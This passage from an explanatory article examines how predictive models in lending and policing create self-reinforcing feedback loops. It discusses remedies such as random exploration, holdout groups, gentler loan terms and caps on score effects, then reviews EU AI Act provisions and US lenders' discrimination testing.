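With the same gains and losses, the 850 ordinary loans in the example earn 110,500. If 60% of the 50 exploratory borrowers repay, the lender loses 4,000 on them, or about 4% of that profit. It breaks even on these loans if 71% of the borrowers repay and loses 25,000 if none do.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a loan may also harm a borrower who cannot repay it, by hurting their finances and severely damaging their credit score. When Kreditech approved applicants without its scoring model, two-thirds of them defaulted. At that rate, 50 exploratory loans would lead to about 33 defaults. A lender could limit the harm by keeping these loans small, or by not reporting defaults on them to credit bureaus.

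A lender that explores purely at random also learns very little about small groups. If a group makes up 4% of unfamiliar applicants, it receives about two of the 50 loans each year, so a 200-loan trial would take 100 years. Keswani and colleagues therefore allow the lender to favour applicants with more favourable predictions, or groups that are common among unfamiliar applicants. Favouring applicants with better predictions reduces losses but can repeat the model's bias.

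In policing, the burden of exploration falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. In Harcourt's example, 10,000 random searches catch 640 offenders and the same number of profiled searches catch 680. If the police made a tenth of their searches at random and profiled the rest, they would catch 676, only four fewer than by profiling alone. But those 1,000 random searches would include only about 200 members of the minority, too few to show reliably in one year whether its offending rate is 8% or 6%, and more than nine in ten of the people searched would be innocent.

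Many legal systems require grounds for suspicion before officers search a person, which may rule out random searches. Random patrols of places are easier to justify, because a passing police car imposes much less on residents than a search does. But they still take officers away from places where residents may want them.

### Holdout groups

Exploration provides outcomes for people the model would refuse. An organisation can also keep a permanent holdout group: it chooses a small share of cases at random, ignores the model's predictions for them, and keeps doing so through every round of retraining. This lets it continually compare results under the model with what happens when the model has no influence.

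Suppose the lender in the postcode example has 50,000 borrowers who would pay the surcharge, and it exempts a random 2% of them. If 15% of those 1,000 people default, compared with 20% of the others, the surcharge is causing defaults. A group of 1,000 is large enough to detect this difference. The lender gives up the surcharges from this group but avoids about 50 defaults, so the holdout may pay for itself.

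Training the model only on the holdout group weakens the loop but does not remove the harm. In the group A example, borrowers default at a rate of 10% plus half their predicted risk. A model trained on the holdout predicts 10%. The lender uses that prediction to set everyone else's surcharge, and 15% of them default. That is lower than the 20% that ordinary retraining leads to, but the surcharge still keeps it five percentage points above the 10% baseline. The model will also look badly calibrated, because it predicts 10% for people who default at 15%. An analyst who tries to correct this by retraining on everyone will restart the loop.

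Holdouts are harder to defend when the model's decisions help people. A hospital that flags patients for extra care would have to withhold that care from some patients who need it. Rotating people through the holdout shares the burden, but short stays can miss effects that take years to appear, such as a damaged credit history. A holdout also misses harm that spreads from one borrower to another, as does any experiment that randomises individuals.

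### When the records are already right

Better data cannot end a behaviour loop, because the extra defaults really happen. A holdout can reveal their cause, but someone still has to act on that finding.

One option is to keep the prediction but change the decision based on it. The lender could respond to a high predicted risk by offering lower monthly payments over a longer term. If this help, in proportion to predicted risk, prevents as many defaults as the surcharge caused, the feedback strength for group A changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the prediction settles at 0.10/1.5, or about 6.7%, instead of 20%. Similarly, sending deputies to look for offences by a teenager on a risk list may add to the record that put the teenager there, while sending a youth worker might make the next offence less likely.

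Help costs money, and whether it works has to be tested. If a manager later sees that only 6.7% of the group default and cancels the help as unnecessary, defaults will rise to 10% even without a surcharge.

Another option is to limit how much a score can change a borrower's terms, which matters most where feedback is strongest. If defaults rise at a constant rate as the surcharge increases, halving the surcharge at every level of risk halves the strength of the feedback.

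| Group | Default rate without feedback | With the full surcharge | With half the surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |

The gap between the groups falls from 30 percentage points to about three. Replacing sharp cut-offs with gradual changes in terms could also help, because losing a few points on a credit score would no longer turn an approval into a refusal. If a limit stops a lender from charging risky borrowers more, the lender may refuse them instead and so learn nothing about how they repay. The limit would then have replaced a behaviour loop with a recording loop. Regularisation also restrains the predictions but makes them less well calibrated.

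A temporary change is sometimes enough to break a loop. In models like Coate and Loury's, the same group can settle at either of two stable outcomes, and a temporary change can move it from one to the other. Suppose the employer in the earlier example starts hiring east-siders who pass the test, although only 30% of them are qualified. For every 100 applicants, it hires 27 qualified people and 28 unqualified ones, for a net loss of 30. But people on the east side now have a reason to take the course. Once 60% of them are qualified, the employer gains 60 per 100 applicants in every later round, so continuing is in its own interest. The subsidy for the mainstream bank in the subprime trap works in a similar way.

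The push fails if people do not expect it to last, or if one employer is too small to change their decisions. It also fails when there is only one stable outcome. If the lender waived group A's surcharge for a year and then resumed its usual practice, retraining would gradually bring the default rate back to 20%.

### The accuracy objection

Ending a loop can make a model look worse. In the earlier example of credit scores that cause some defaults, removing that effect would cut the overall default rate from 17.5% to 12.5%, but the score's discrimination, meaning its ability to distinguish borrowers who default from those who repay, would fall from 0.72 to 0.67.

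Many lenders would probably reject such a change. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Several said that firms tolerate very little loss of performance. One recalled modellers arguing that "a .000001 change" in predictive performance was meaningful. Some firms accepted a loss of 1–2% in exchange for smaller gaps between groups. The fall from 0.72 to 0.67 is about 7%, even though accuracy is lost here only because some defaults no longer happen.

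The interviews also suggest that lenders would resist the targeted exploration that Keswani and colleagues propose. US law prohibits lending decisions based on race, and many firms take this to mean that they should not use data on race at any point in building a model. Many do not let their model builders see it. Approving applicants by a plain lottery avoids this problem, unlike approving more people from an under-represented racial group, but it can give two applicants with identical files different answers.

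### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs will shape the data a system later takes in, and must put suitable measures in place against any loops that remain. High-risk uses under the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness.

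The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

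The wording also leaves gaps. A lender that replaces its model each year with one fitted to newer data could argue that no single system "continues to learn", and that refitting the same formula does not change an old system's design. It is unclear whether an accurate prediction counts as biased if the lender's own surcharge made it accurate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A self-fulfilling prediction may not disrupt performance, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss it.

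A recital to the AI Act states that providers should monitor high-risk systems after release, partly to catch risks from continued learning. But this monitoring excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. If patrol records count as such data, a software vendor may lack the information it needs to find a recording loop.

Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. It does not apply to software like PredPol's, which forecasts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them. The word "solely" may also exempt systems that combine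 a profile with other evidence.

Place-based software can still produce a loop. In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated predictive policing and found that bias can grow over time as a system's outputs feed back into its data. Like the Oakland and Baltimore studies, the simulation shows what could happen under the researchers' assumptions, and it is not evidence that any European police force has experienced this.

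The July 2026 regulation also made it easier to look for loops. Under strict safeguards, it lets developers and users of many AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It does not require anyone to do so for systems outside the high-risk category.

### Do lenders' discrimination tests look for loops?

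US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, which might help them notice a loop. Black and colleagues found that every regulated institution in their study had a team for this work. Reviewers typically check whether any input is a stand-in for race or another protected trait. For the riskiest models, they also compare outcomes between groups, for example by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If they find a large gap, they look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most firms search by removing one input at a time and retraining, though a few compare thousands of candidate models.

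These tests compare groups at one moment, so they can reveal a gap but cannot show whether the lender's own decisions widened it. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's historic rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparity worse. In the postcode example, the retrained model's prediction matches the historic rate of 20%, so the model would pass even if earlier surcharges had produced that rate.

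Removing inputs from a model could weaken a loop that depends on a proxy for group membership, such as a postcode, even if nobody knew the loop existed. But a lender that judges alternative models by how well they fit past defaults will tend to keep the inputs that predict the defaults its own loan terms caused.

None of the routine tests that participants described involves random approvals, a holdout group or a comparison of outcomes under different terms. However, the study does not establish that lenders never look for loops. None of the researchers' published interview questions was about feedback, and neither was any theme in their coding scheme. Lenders' other departments may check for loops, and the sample included nobody from smaller institutions.

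Regulators could probably change this by asking. Participants said government examinations, more than lawsuits, determined which tests they ran, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". That pressure is weakening in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unintentional but unjustified disparities from its main fair-lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits them. The examinations also cover lenders but not the companies that sell credit scores, and those scores provide the best evidence so far that a prediction can cause default.
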